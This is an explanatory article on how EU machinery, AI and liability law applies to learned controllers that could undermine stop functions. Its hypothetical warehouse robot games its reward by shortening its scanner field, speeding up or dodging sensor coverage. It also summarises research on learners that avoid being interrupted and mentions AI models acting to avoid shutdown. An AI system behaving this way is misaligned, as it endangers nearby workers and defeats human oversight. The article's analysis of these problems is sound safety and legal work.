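# How EU machinery, AI and product liability law treats machines that can change their own safety functions

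## Which laws apply to a machine run by AI, and to whom?

European Union law treats a machine run by artificial intelligence first of all as a machine. Anyone who sells a robot arm, a packaging line or a robotic mower in the EU must show that it is safe, whether a programmer wrote its control software or training produced it. The main rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which on 20 January 2027 replaces a directive from 2006.

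Two other laws matter nearly as much. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems in general, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has reduced its direct effect on machinery. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, governs who pays when a defective product hurts someone. A regulation applies directly in every Member State, while a directive requires each one to adapt its own law, so an injured person sues under that national law.

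### Machines, safety functions and learned controllers

The Machinery Regulation defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a specific application and a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. Lifting gear counts even if it is hand-powered. Circular saws, metal presses and the lifts in car repair shops are all machinery, as is a group of machines under common control, such as a conveyor and the robot that stacks boxes from it. An assembly that lacks only the software for its intended application is already machinery, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rules by shipping the hardware first and uploading the software later. "Partly completed machinery" cannot perform a specific application by itself. The usual example is a bare robot arm sold for someone else to build into a larger installation.

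A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. For example, many lawnmowers stop the blade when the user lets go of a bar on the handle. A safety function that stops hazardous movement, as this one does, is called a stop function. A sensor may trigger a stop function, as when a robot arm halts because someone has opened the gate to its enclosure (a protective stop), or a person may trigger it by pressing a red button (an emergency stop).

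Machines must have an emergency stop, except for portable hand-held or hand-guided machines and those where an emergency stop would not lessen the risk. The device must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and it must work in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Under the Regulation, the emergency stop is a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

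The ordinary stop control must take priority over the start controls. Once the machine has stopped, the energy supply to the actuators (the motors and cylinders that move it) must be off. If a machine needs to pause with the power still on, the manufacturer must ensure that the stop is monitored and maintained. When software controls the machine, relying on that monitoring is quite different from relying on the power being off.

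A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. For example, a robotic mower might learn from thousands of photographs to tell grass from flower beds. Training adjusts numbers in the mower's model called parameters. If the manufacturer fixes the parameters before the mower goes on sale, the mower runs on a frozen model. If the mower keeps adjusting them based on what it encounters in the garden, it still has a learned controller, but one that changes after leaving the factory. The Machinery Regulation does not use the terms "learned controller" or "frozen model". It refers to "self-evolving behaviour", which it does not define.

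### What falls outside the Machinery Regulation

Many of the Machinery Regulation's exclusions concern products with their own EU rules: cars, lorries and their trailers, motorcycles, farm and forestry tractors, and aircraft equipment so far as aviation law covers the same safety requirements. The Regulation still covers machinery mounted on a road vehicle, so it applies to the loading crane on a lorry but not to the lorry's self-driving system. It also excludes seagoing ships and the machinery installed on board.

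Weapons and machines specially designed for military or police purposes are excluded. The research exclusion covers only machines specially designed and constructed for research, for temporary use in laboratories. A university that buys a standard industrial robot arm can hardly rely on it, since the arm was not specially designed for research. Other exclusions include fairground equipment, mine winding gear, machines that move performers on stage, and some machines for nuclear installations. Household appliances, information technology equipment and most office machines are also excluded insofar as EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them, as it does household robot vacuum cleaners.

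A product that falls outside machinery law can still fall under liability law. The Product Liability Directive covers all movable goods and software, with narrow exceptions such as free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. It covers both the self-driving lorry and the robot vacuum cleaner.

### From essential requirements to the CE mark

EU product safety law divides the work between legislators, standards bodies, companies and authorities. Legislators set the goals, which for machinery are the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III to the Regulation. These requirements bind every manufacturer but mostly leave open how to meet them. For example, Annex III requires an emergency stop to act "as quickly as possible" but gives no specific time.

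The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. The manufacturer sets the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be. It must eliminate hazards where it can, then add protective measures, such as guards, against those that remain. Only then may it rely on warning the user, and it can't use a warning in place of a guard.

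Technical detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a machine conforms to a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. *Standards and Safety* (Dassa, 2026), an overview for the particle physics laboratory CERN, illustrates this with pressure vessels, which fall under the same system. The law on pressure equipment requires adequate strength and safety factors, and the harmonised standard for unfired vessels, at more than 1,200 pages, supplies the calculations, materials and inspections.

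Harmonised standards are voluntary, but departing from them takes extra work. CERN built a small carbon dioxide vessel whose body material followed harmonised standards and whose domed ends followed an American standard, and it had to prepare a separate appraisal of the material for the ends. For machinery, the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers, and under the Machinery Regulation a Member State must act against a machine that presents a risk even if it complies with Annex III. Dassa's statement that a vessel built to harmonised standards automatically complies with the law would therefore be a little too strong for machinery.

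Standards also take six years to produce on average, which the Commission wants to cut to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). For the AI Act's standards on high-risk systems, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, lists two missed deadlines and only one published harmonised standard, on quality management. If standards are not delivered, the Commission may under certain conditions adopt "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards.

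The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the machine meets the requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer does this alone. Annex I to the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Part B covers familiar dangerous machines such as circular saws and presses, along with devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. Manufacturers may assess these products alone only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to that category and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a Member State has designated to assess products.

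A notified body must assess products listed in Part A. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists the six categories. Four are mechanical, including vehicle servicing lifts. The other two are safety components and embedded systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour".

The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and affixes the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement, though people often take it for an official seal of approval. If a notified body took part, its identification number usually follows the mark.

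Authorities become involved mainly after that. National market surveillance authorities can evaluate a machine they have reason to think is dangerous, order corrections, and have it withdrawn or recalled if the company does not act. They can also demand the source code or programming logic in the technical file if they need it to check compliance. It is doubtful how much they could learn from a learned controller's code alone, because the trained parameters largely determine its behaviour.

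The Commission is reviewing the laws behind this system, which cover standards, product marketing and market surveillance. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) groups these reviews under the name "European product act".

### The companies and people involved

A robot that sorts parcels in a warehouse, for example, may involve four suppliers. One makes the light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when a person breaks them. A second trains the model that decides how to grip each parcel. A third makes the arm, and a fourth, the system integrator, combines the arm, gripper, model, conveyor and light curtain into a working installation. The warehouse company buys the installation, and its employees work beside it.

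The Machinery Regulation places its duties on manufacturers, their authorised representatives, importers and distributors. It does not use most of the job titles above, so the practical question is which of the companies counts as a manufacturer.

A safety component that its maker sells independently, such as a light curtain, is a product in its own right and needs its own conformity assessment and CE mark. The component supplier is responsible for both. The definition of a safety component includes software.

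Under the Machinery Regulation, an AI model developer's duties depend on what it supplies. If it sells a trained model separately as a safety component, for example software that recognises people and triggers the stop, it is the manufacturer of that component. If it only supplies the gripping model to the integrator, it has no duties under the Regulation, because that model has no safety function even though it moves the arm. Under the Product Liability Directive, however, software is a product whatever its function, and the company that develops it is a manufacturer.

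The machine manufacturer in this example made a bare arm, so it has the duties for partly completed machinery. It must meet the requirements relevant to the arm, provide assembly instructions, and issue a declaration of incorporation instead of a declaration of conformity. The integrator that turns the parts into an installation that works as a whole, and markets it under its own name, is the manufacturer of that installation. It must assess the risks of the combination, including those that arise only when the parts work together.

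An employer is normally only the machine's user, and national worker-protection rules then apply to it. The Regulation lets Member States make such rules as long as they do not allow changes to the machine that are incompatible with the Regulation. But an employer is a manufacturer if its own engineers build the installation for use in its own warehouse, or if it makes a "substantial modification", a change large enough in law to shift the manufacturer's duties to whoever carries it out.

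Under the Product Liability Directive, any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation, even if they did not buy it. This covers both an employee and a visiting delivery driver. The warehouse company cannot use the Directive to recover the value of crushed parcels, because it is not a natural person and the Directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

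### Compliance, duties after sale and compensation

A company can be responsible for a machine in three senses, which the laws treat separately. One is a duty to the public authorities to ensure that the machine complies before it is sold. A manufacturer that skips the conformity assessment breaks the law even if the machine never hurts anyone, and the Member State can impose penalties.

A manufacturer's duties continue after sale, while the machine is in use. A manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities if it presents a risk. It must also keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. Manufacturers of connected products may have further duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The Act's reporting obligations took effect on 11 September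 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

An injured person claims compensation from the companies liable for the product, and a court decides the claim. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. A missing CE mark alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. A company can be liable even if its technical file is complete, because a product is defective if it fails to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

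### Which law applies when

These laws apply from different dates, and the wording of one had to be corrected. The Product Liability Directive originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive continued to apply only to those placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a machine first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing "9 December" to "8 December".

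| Date | Law | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Governs machines first placed on the market up to this date. Sellers may go on supplying compliant ones afterwards. |
| Since 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Removes most of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI in machinery and obliges the Commission to write equivalents into the Machinery Regulation. |
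| After 8 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 | Governs compensation for products placed on the market or put into service after this date. Directive 85/374/EEC still covers earlier ones. |
| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Replaces the Machinery Directive and brings in the rules on self-evolving behaviour. |
| By 2 August 2028 | Delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation | Due to add the specific requirements for high-risk AI systems in machinery. |

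A sorting robot placed on the market on 15 December 2026 comes under the old machinery law and the new liability law. An identical robot placed on the market in February 2027 comes under the new Machinery Regulation, quite possibly without the additional AI requirements, which may not apply until August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, points out that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet. The Regulation's essential requirements still apply in full, so for up to eighteen months manufacturers will have to work out largely for themselves what those requirements mean for a learned controller.

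## How can a learned controller make a stop function fail?

A learned controller can defeat a stop function even if nobody designed it to and every component works. How this happens matters legally because different companies may have built the sensor, trained the controller and combined the two.

### A warehouse robot with a laser scanner

For example, a warehouse robot might carry boxes from the shelves to the packing area, along aisles where people also walk. A learned motion controller sets its speed and path. The developer trained the controller with reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Here the reward rises with the number of boxes delivered per hour.

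The robot also has a conventional laser scanner with no learned parts. The scanner sweeps a beam across the floor ahead and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The manufacturer has set a protective field that reaches 1.0 m in front of the robot. When a person enters the field, the scanner triggers a protective stop and the brakes halt the robot. This protects the person only if the robot's stopping distance is shorter than the field.

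The stop can fail in four ways. The manufacturer may have replaced the scanner with a learned detector, which misjudges a scene or drifts as it keeps learning. The controller may change a setting that the scanner relies on. The scanner and brakes may work as built, but the controller drives the robot in conditions they were not designed for. Or the stop command may pass through the controller, which does not carry it out.

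### A learned safety function

A laser scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so it stops the robot for both. A manufacturer that wants fewer needless stops might instead use a camera and a trained model that stops the robot only for people. The model is then part of the safety function, which fails if the model does not detect a person.

Even a frozen model can misjudge a scene that differs from its training data, such as a worker kneeling behind a roll of plastic wrap. If the model keeps learning after sale, its stop decisions can also become less reliable. Suppose workers press a button to release the robot after a false alarm, and the model treats each press as evidence that it should not have stopped. After several hundred presses in aisles littered with plastic, it may need much stronger evidence before it orders a stop, and may miss a person it would have detected on the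 day of sale.

Testing cannot rule this out. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, explains that engineers use neural networks for tasks such as detecting a human in a camera image because these tasks are so hard to specify by hand. For the same reason, engineers have no complete specification against which to check the trained model. The paper finds no method that produces hard evidence that a network will perform as intended in every situation. Safety engineers therefore typically make other, independent channels responsible for safety instead of the learned part. In the warehouse, this could mean keeping the laser scanner and allowing the camera to add stops but never to cancel them.

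On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and up to nine passengers were hurt, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Starship said the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the vehicle and pedestrian signals. It is not clear whether a trained model read the signal, and no stop function is known to have failed, but a learned detector that has to recognise people would face similarly confusing scenes.

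### A changed setting

Many scanners can store several protective fields. A robot moving slowly past a shelf needs a short field, because a long one would make it stop for the shelf. At full speed, it needs a long one. If the learned controller selects the field, it can choose the short one and still drive at full speed. The robot would then stop less often, deliver more boxes and earn more reward. The scanner would still trigger a stop for anyone in the active field, but too late for the robot to avoid hitting them.

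Engineers can prevent this by giving the controller no access to the scanner's settings, but indirect access is easier to overlook. For example, the scanner may select its field based on the robot's speed. If the controller estimates that speed, an error in the estimate changes the field too. A map of areas closed to the robot creates the same problem if the controller can update it.

People have caused accidents by making changes of this kind. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* describes one in the United States in May 2019, based on a report by the US workplace safety regulator. A worker was putting labels on pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless transporter. Someone had changed the vehicle's software so that it treated a previously excluded area as free. The vehicle set down a pallet of tiles where she was working and pinned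 her against another, dislocating and fracturing her hip. A colleague tried to press the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. There is no sign that the vehicle had a learned controller, and the entry gives no cause for the emergency stop's failure. But the accident shows that changing one setting can remove a protection while the vehicle otherwise runs as programmed.

### A robot outside its design conditions

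A stop function can also fail when no one has changed its settings and no part is defective. The distance a robot needs to stop has two parts. During the reaction time *t*, while the scanner detects the person and the brakes engage, the robot continues at its speed *v* and covers *v·t*. It then slows at a steady rate *a*. Braking takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The total is:

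stopping distance = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The figures below are for a hypothetical robot. They are based on a reaction time of 0.2 s and a person standing still at the edge of the 1.0 m field.

| Speed | Braking rate | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Does the 1.0 m field protect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 0.30 m | 0.56 m | 0.86 m | Yes |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 0.40 m | 1.00 m | 1.40 m | No |
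| 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.30 m | 0.75 m | 1.05 m | No |

Suppose the manufacturer chose the field for a robot that travels at 1.5 m/s. If the controller learns that it delivers more boxes at 2.0 m/s and speeds up, the speed rises by a third but the stopping distance rises by more than 60%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The scanner detects the person on time and the brakes work at full strength, but the robot still hits the person at about 1.3 m/s. With these figures, the field protects people only up to a robot speed of about 1.64 m/s.

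Other conditions matter besides speed. The robot in the last row of the table keeps to 1.5 m/s but brakes less sharply, perhaps because the controller has learned to carry heavier loads, and it overshoots the field by 5 cm. A person walking towards the robot leaves even less room. Switching to a shorter field also matters. By the formula, a 0.5 m field is enough at 1.0 m/s, where the robot needs 0.45 m, but far too short at 1.5 m/s.

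In 2015, a driverless forklift killed a warehouse worker in Washington State even though its automatic stop had worked. According to eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, the forklift stopped and sounded its alarm, probably because torn plastic wrap had entered its sensor field. Investigators believe that the worker reached under the raised forks, outside the sensors' coverage, to remove the plastic. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed its task and lowered the forks onto him. The manual told workers to trigger an emergency stop before clearing an obstacle, but he had apparently not done so. The vehicle was conventional, and the worker departed from the conditions its designers had assumed. A learned controller could also depart from such conditions, and could do so without breaking any written instruction.

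### A stop command that passes through the controller

In the simplest design, the scanner's signal directly cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes, and nothing the controller computes can prevent that. In another design, the scanner sends a message to the controller, which is supposed to stop the robot, so the stop depends on how a trained model responds to that input.

A model may respond badly to a stop signal because of ordinary flaws in its training. If stop signals were rare in training, the model had few examples to learn from. If they came only when the robot was moving slowly with a light load, its response at full speed with a heavy load is largely extrapolated from those cases. The model might also slow down without stopping completely, if it received nearly as much reward for that in training.

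Designers sometimes have a good reason to accept this dependence instead of cutting the power at once. A two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone, so its designer may prefer to let the controller bring it to a stable standing position first. That reason hardly applies to the warehouse robot, which stands on wheels.

### Why training can produce such behaviour

All of this can happen without a fault in the code. Training reinforces behaviour that earns reward, and stopping reduces reward because a stationary robot delivers nothing. If the reward counts only boxes delivered per hour, the length of the scanner's field and the stopping distance do not affect the score, so a controller that drives at 2.0 m/s scores better than one that drives at 1.5 m/s.

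The developer might try to correct this by deducting points for every protective stop, hoping to teach the robot to keep away from people. Some controllers would learn to do that. Others could avoid the deduction by approaching people from an angle that the scanner does not cover, or by selecting a shorter scanner field, so the number of stops can fall while the danger grows.

Interruptions also change what a robot learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analyses the problem mathematically and illustrates it with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, so it ought to learn to work outside. However, it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, which gives it a reward of 0. These interventions distort a reward that was correct for the task, because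 they lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5 and so give the robot more incentive to stay indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong propose to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour instead of a part of its task. A learning method is "safely interruptible", roughly, if it eventually chooses its actions as though nobody would ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so. Whether a method has this property can depend on a small detail of its arithmetic. They compare two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both keep a table of values *Q(s, a)*, the estimated long-run reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they adjust the estimate towards a target:

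- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* · max *Q(s′, a′)*, where the maximum is over all actions available in the next situation *s′*
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* · *Q(s′, a′)*, where *a′* is the action the robot actually takes next

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If a person forces the robot to stop, Sarsa uses the forced stop as *a′*, and its low value counts against the action that led there. Q-learning uses the best available action, whatever the robot was forced to do. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action the robot would have chosen for itself.

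The distortion can be permanent. In another of their examples, the learner can collect a reward of 0.9 at every step, or collect 1 by going to a place where an override may force it into an action worth 0. With *γ* at 0.5, going there is worth 2 in total if nobody intervenes, compared with 1.8 for staying away. When overrides take effect at least half the time, going there is worth no more than 1.75. The learner then permanently avoids the only place where anyone could interrupt it.

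These results concern idealised learners and apply only partly to real robots. The proof for Q-learning assumes unlimited practice in a world with a finite number of situations, each of which the learner can always reach again. A warehouse where the robot can injure someone does not meet these conditions. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without necessarily estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers train many robot controllers with such methods.

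Safe interruptibility would not solve the stopping-distance problem either. A controller that learns as though no one will ever interrupt it won't learn to slow down because of the scanner, so it will drive at 2.0 m/s if that delivers the most boxes. Freezing the model before sale would prevent it from learning from stops in the customer's warehouse, but would not remove any behaviour it learned from stops during training.

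In recent tests, AI models have acted to avoid shutdown. The warehouse controller can make a stop function fail without this capability, because a faster route or a shorter field can raise its reward even if it has no representation of being switched off.

### Evidence from real machines

Public evidence that a learned controller has defeated a stop function on a real machine is weak. Few documented incidents or court filings from 2025 and 2026 come close to showing this, and the ones described here do not establish it.

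The most detailed allegations concern Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it in a federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges in the complaint that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 mm deep in the steel door, and that in tests the robot produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He pressed for an emergency stop button to protect staff working near the robots, and he claims the company at first cooperated and then more or less abandoned the project, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. He had also recommended in writing that Figure maintain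 a certified emergency-stop system, according to a summary by the law firm DDG.

Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are false. Those claims are about the company neglecting its emergency stop, so even if a court accepted all of them, they would not show that a controller had overcome one.

In September 2026, a humanoid robot in China was filmed kicking a remote control out of an engineer's hand during a test, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). The robot was supposed to mimic human movements and seems to have malfunctioned. The report does not indicate that the remote was a stop device, or that the kick was anything more than a badly timed movement. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) covers a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that a delivery robot struck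 her repeatedly. If so, the robot kept moving after the first contact, but that alone does not show whether a stop function failed or what kind of software controlled it.

Broader evidence of harm is no more specific. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a study of the risks of AI systems that act in the physical world, cites several reports of rising industrial injuries after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Such increases may have many causes, including faster work and closer contact between people and machines. The study also describes the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to behave as intended in the real world. This difficulty makes it more plausible that a controller could fail to carry out a stop, but does not show that one has.

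The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no system for tracking near misses, and a company without one would have little to report. Accident records may also lack the detail needed to identify these failures. The entry on the worker pinned by the pallet in 2019 records that the emergency stop failed, but not why.

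## What must a machine that changes its own behaviour do under the Machinery Regulation?

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design control systems that cannot prevent a machine from being stopped, whether or not those systems were produced by training. It is much harder to show, before sale, that a machine that keeps learning will still meet this requirement a year later.

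The rules are in Annex III, mostly in section 1.2.1 on control systems. Most of that section applies to every machine, so it covers both frozen models and controllers that keep learning. A few requirements apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether these requirements cover a frozen model.

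The table applies the main requirements to the warehouse robot and the four ways its stop can fail.

| Requirement in Annex III | Learned detector misses a person | Controller changes a setting | Robot drives too fast or too heavily loaded | Controller does not carry out a stop command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hazardous changes to settings or rules (1.2.1) | Only if the detector has changed since sale | Yes | Only if the controller raised a limit | No |
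| No action beyond the defined task and movement space (1.2.1) | No | Only for a map of closed areas | Only if the task definition limits speed and load | No |
| Protective devices stay fully effective or give a stop command (1.2.1) | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Nothing prevents a stop after the command (1.2.1) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Normal, operational and emergency stops (1.2.4) | No | No | No | Yes, but not for driving |
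| Protection against corruption (1.1.9) | Doubtful | Probably | No | No |
| Protective devices hard to bypass and far enough from danger (1.4.1) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe braking in all permitted conditions (3.3.3) | No | Probably | Only within the permitted speed and load | Yes |

### Changes to settings and rules

The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. For the warehouse robot, one limit would be that the scanner's 1.0 m field protects a person only if the robot drives at about 1.64 m/s or slower and brakes at 2.0 m/s². Once these limits are set, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The ban expressly includes changes made during the machine's learning phase.

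Section 1.2.1 contains this ban twice, in slightly different words. In one version, "generated by the machinery" could describe the settings instead of the changes, and a scanner field that a technician entered at the factory would then fall outside the ban. The other version has a comma before "generated", so the words clearly describe the changes. The manufacturer must therefore prevent the machine from making hazardous changes to any setting, whoever chose the original value.

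This rule applies to a controller that selects a short scanner field and then drives at full speed. It also applies to a learned detector that has become less likely to stop the machine after several hundred presses of the release button, provided that a trained model's parameters count as "settings or rules". They probably do, because learning consists of changing parameters, and the reference to a learning phase would otherwise cover very little. Section 1.2.1 also forbids the machine's parameters to change "in an uncontrolled way" where this could be hazardous. A manufacturer's argument that its training algorithm controls every update is weak unless someone has shown that the updates keep the detector reliable.

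A frozen detector does not change its own behaviour, so if it overlooks a worker kneeling behind plastic wrap, other requirements must cover the failure. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command, and errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Section 1.2.1 opens with a general duty to design control systems so that they prevent hazardous situations. That duty applies whether or not anyone can identify an error, which matters here because it is debatable whether missing the worker is an "error" when the model computes exactly what its training made it compute.

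### The task, the space and the speed

A self-evolving machine's control system must not cause it to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". In the recitals, which explain the Regulation's aims, the European Union describes machines that do defined tasks in structured environments but can learn new actions there. The requirement limits those new actions to the defined task and space. It clearly rules out a robot updating its own map and driving into a closed area.

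Requiring a machine to stay within its defined task and space is less useful for limiting its speed. A robot that carries boxes along a permitted aisle at 2.0 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s is still doing its task in its space, unless the manufacturer has included a maximum speed and load in the definition of the task. A careful manufacturer would do so, and would enforce both limits in a part of the control system that the learned controller cannot change.

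It must also be possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine to maintain its inherent safety. The Regulation does not specify who should be able to do this, or how quickly. The natural correction for the detector that has drifted is to restore the parameters it had at sale, but it will drift again if it then resumes learning from the same button presses. Corrections can also distort learning if the controller treats them as ordinary experience, as in Orseau and Armstrong's example of the robot that learns to stay indoors.

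### When the stop command comes

Two requirements in section 1.2.1 deal directly with a controller that receives a stop command and keeps going. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once the command has been given, and automatic or manual stopping of the moving parts must be "unimpeded". Neither requirement has an exception for learned software. Both predate the current concern with AI. *Horizontal trifft auf Vertikal* (2025), a presentation from IHK, a German chamber of industry and commerce, lists points in section 1.2.1 that are new compared with the old Machinery Directive, and the stopping requirements are not among them.

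If a detector fails to detect a person, it sends no stop command, so the ban on preventing a commanded stop cannot apply. The requirement that automatic stopping be unimpeded is broader. A controller that shortens the scanner's field, so that the stop command comes too late, arguably impedes automatic stopping even though it carries out every command it receives.

Section 1.2.4 adds rules on normal, operational and emergency stops. The normal stop must bring the machine "safely to a complete stop", so a controller that only slows the machine down does not comply. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment whose continued operation would be dangerous, such as a conveyor that feeds a robot arm.

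None of these rules requires the stop signal to bypass the learned controller. The energy supply does not have to be off until the hazardous movement has ended, and an emergency stop may trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary, such as setting down a heavy casting. If a learned controller performs that movement, the manufacturer must still ensure that the movement ends in a stop.

Section 1.2.4 does not apply to the "travelling function" of mobile machines, so it governs the warehouse robot's lifting gear but not its driving. Driving falls under section 3.3.3, which requires braking that ensures safety under all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions "allowed for". If the manufacturer allows 2.0 m/s, the robot must be able to stop safely from that speed, and at the braking rate used earlier, a 1.0 m scanner field is too short. If the controller exceeds an allowed speed of only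 1.5 m/s, the robot is outside the conditions that the braking rule covers, and section 1.2.1 has to cover the failure.

Section 3.3.3 also requires a main stopping device and, where safety requires, an independent emergency device in case the main one fails. It describes the main device as one the driver uses, but an autonomous robot may have no driver. It is therefore unclear whether Annex III expressly requires an emergency stop for the robot's driving, although the manufacturer may well conclude from its own risk assessment that one is needed.

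A controller can also restart a machine too early. After a stop, a machine in automatic mode may restart without human involvement only if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. In 2015, a driverless forklift in Washington State resumed its task with a worker under the forks. A learned controller that did the same would breach this rule even though its stop function had worked.

### Scanners that a controller can get round

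Under section 1.4.1, guards and protective devices must not be easy to bypass or disable, and must be at an adequate distance from the danger zone. For a moving robot, the adequate distance depends on its stopping distance, so a controller that makes the robot move faster can put it in breach even if nobody has altered its safety scanner.

The drafters probably had people in mind, such as a worker who tapes over a sensor to save time. A controller in training might try ten thousand combinations of speed and angle to find one that the scanner misses, which no worker would do. Designers therefore cannot judge how easy a bypass is by the human effort it would take. They have to ask whether the controller can affect the scanner in any way, or whether its training rewards approaching people where the scanner does not reach.

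Section 1.4.3 adds that protective devices may be adjustable only "by means of an intentional action". If a scanner switches between fields according to a fixed rule, the switching is part of its design. A controller that is free to choose any field adjusts the scanner without any person intending that adjustment, which the section appears to forbid. The section also requires a protective device to stop the moving parts if one of its components fails, but this does not help when the scanner is using the wrong field and all its components work.

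### A supervisor at a distance

Chapter 3 has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as the warehouse robot. These are mobile machines with a mode that ensures their essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Such a machine must work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or carry devices "intended to detect" people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

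Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely. This supervisor receives information and alerts, and may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when the supervisor orders an action, so a remote start cannot override the scanner.

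The supervisory function may allow remote actions, including stopping, only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area and "the protective devices are operational". Read literally, the second condition seems to defeat its own purpose, because it would disable the remote stop when the scanner had failed. Annex III partly solves this elsewhere by requiring the robot to stop if a scanner component fails. If the scanner is running with too short a field, it is presumably still "operational", so the robot keeps moving but the supervisor can still stop it.

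That is of little use to someone in the robot's path. In the earlier example of the robot at 2.0 m/s, the collision happens about 0.6 seconds after the scanner detects a person. A supervisor is more likely to help by noticing repeated late stops and taking the robot out of service.

### Is learning a form of corruption?

Section 1.1.9 requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and to protect them against "accidental or intentional corruption". The Regulation does not define corruption. The word plainly covers a hacker's changes to a scanner's settings, but it is less clear whether it covers changes that a machine makes to them by learning.

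The Commission's guide to the Regulation has a chapter on this section. In April 2026 the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which approves the guide, planned to do so chapter by chapter as the text became available. By then, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2026) had its text on section 1.1.9 ready but had not begun on autonomous mobile machinery. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page from a CE-marking software company, the Expert Group endorsed the chapter on corruption and control systems on 5 November 2026, and the Commission released it as a "Temporary and Partial Publication".

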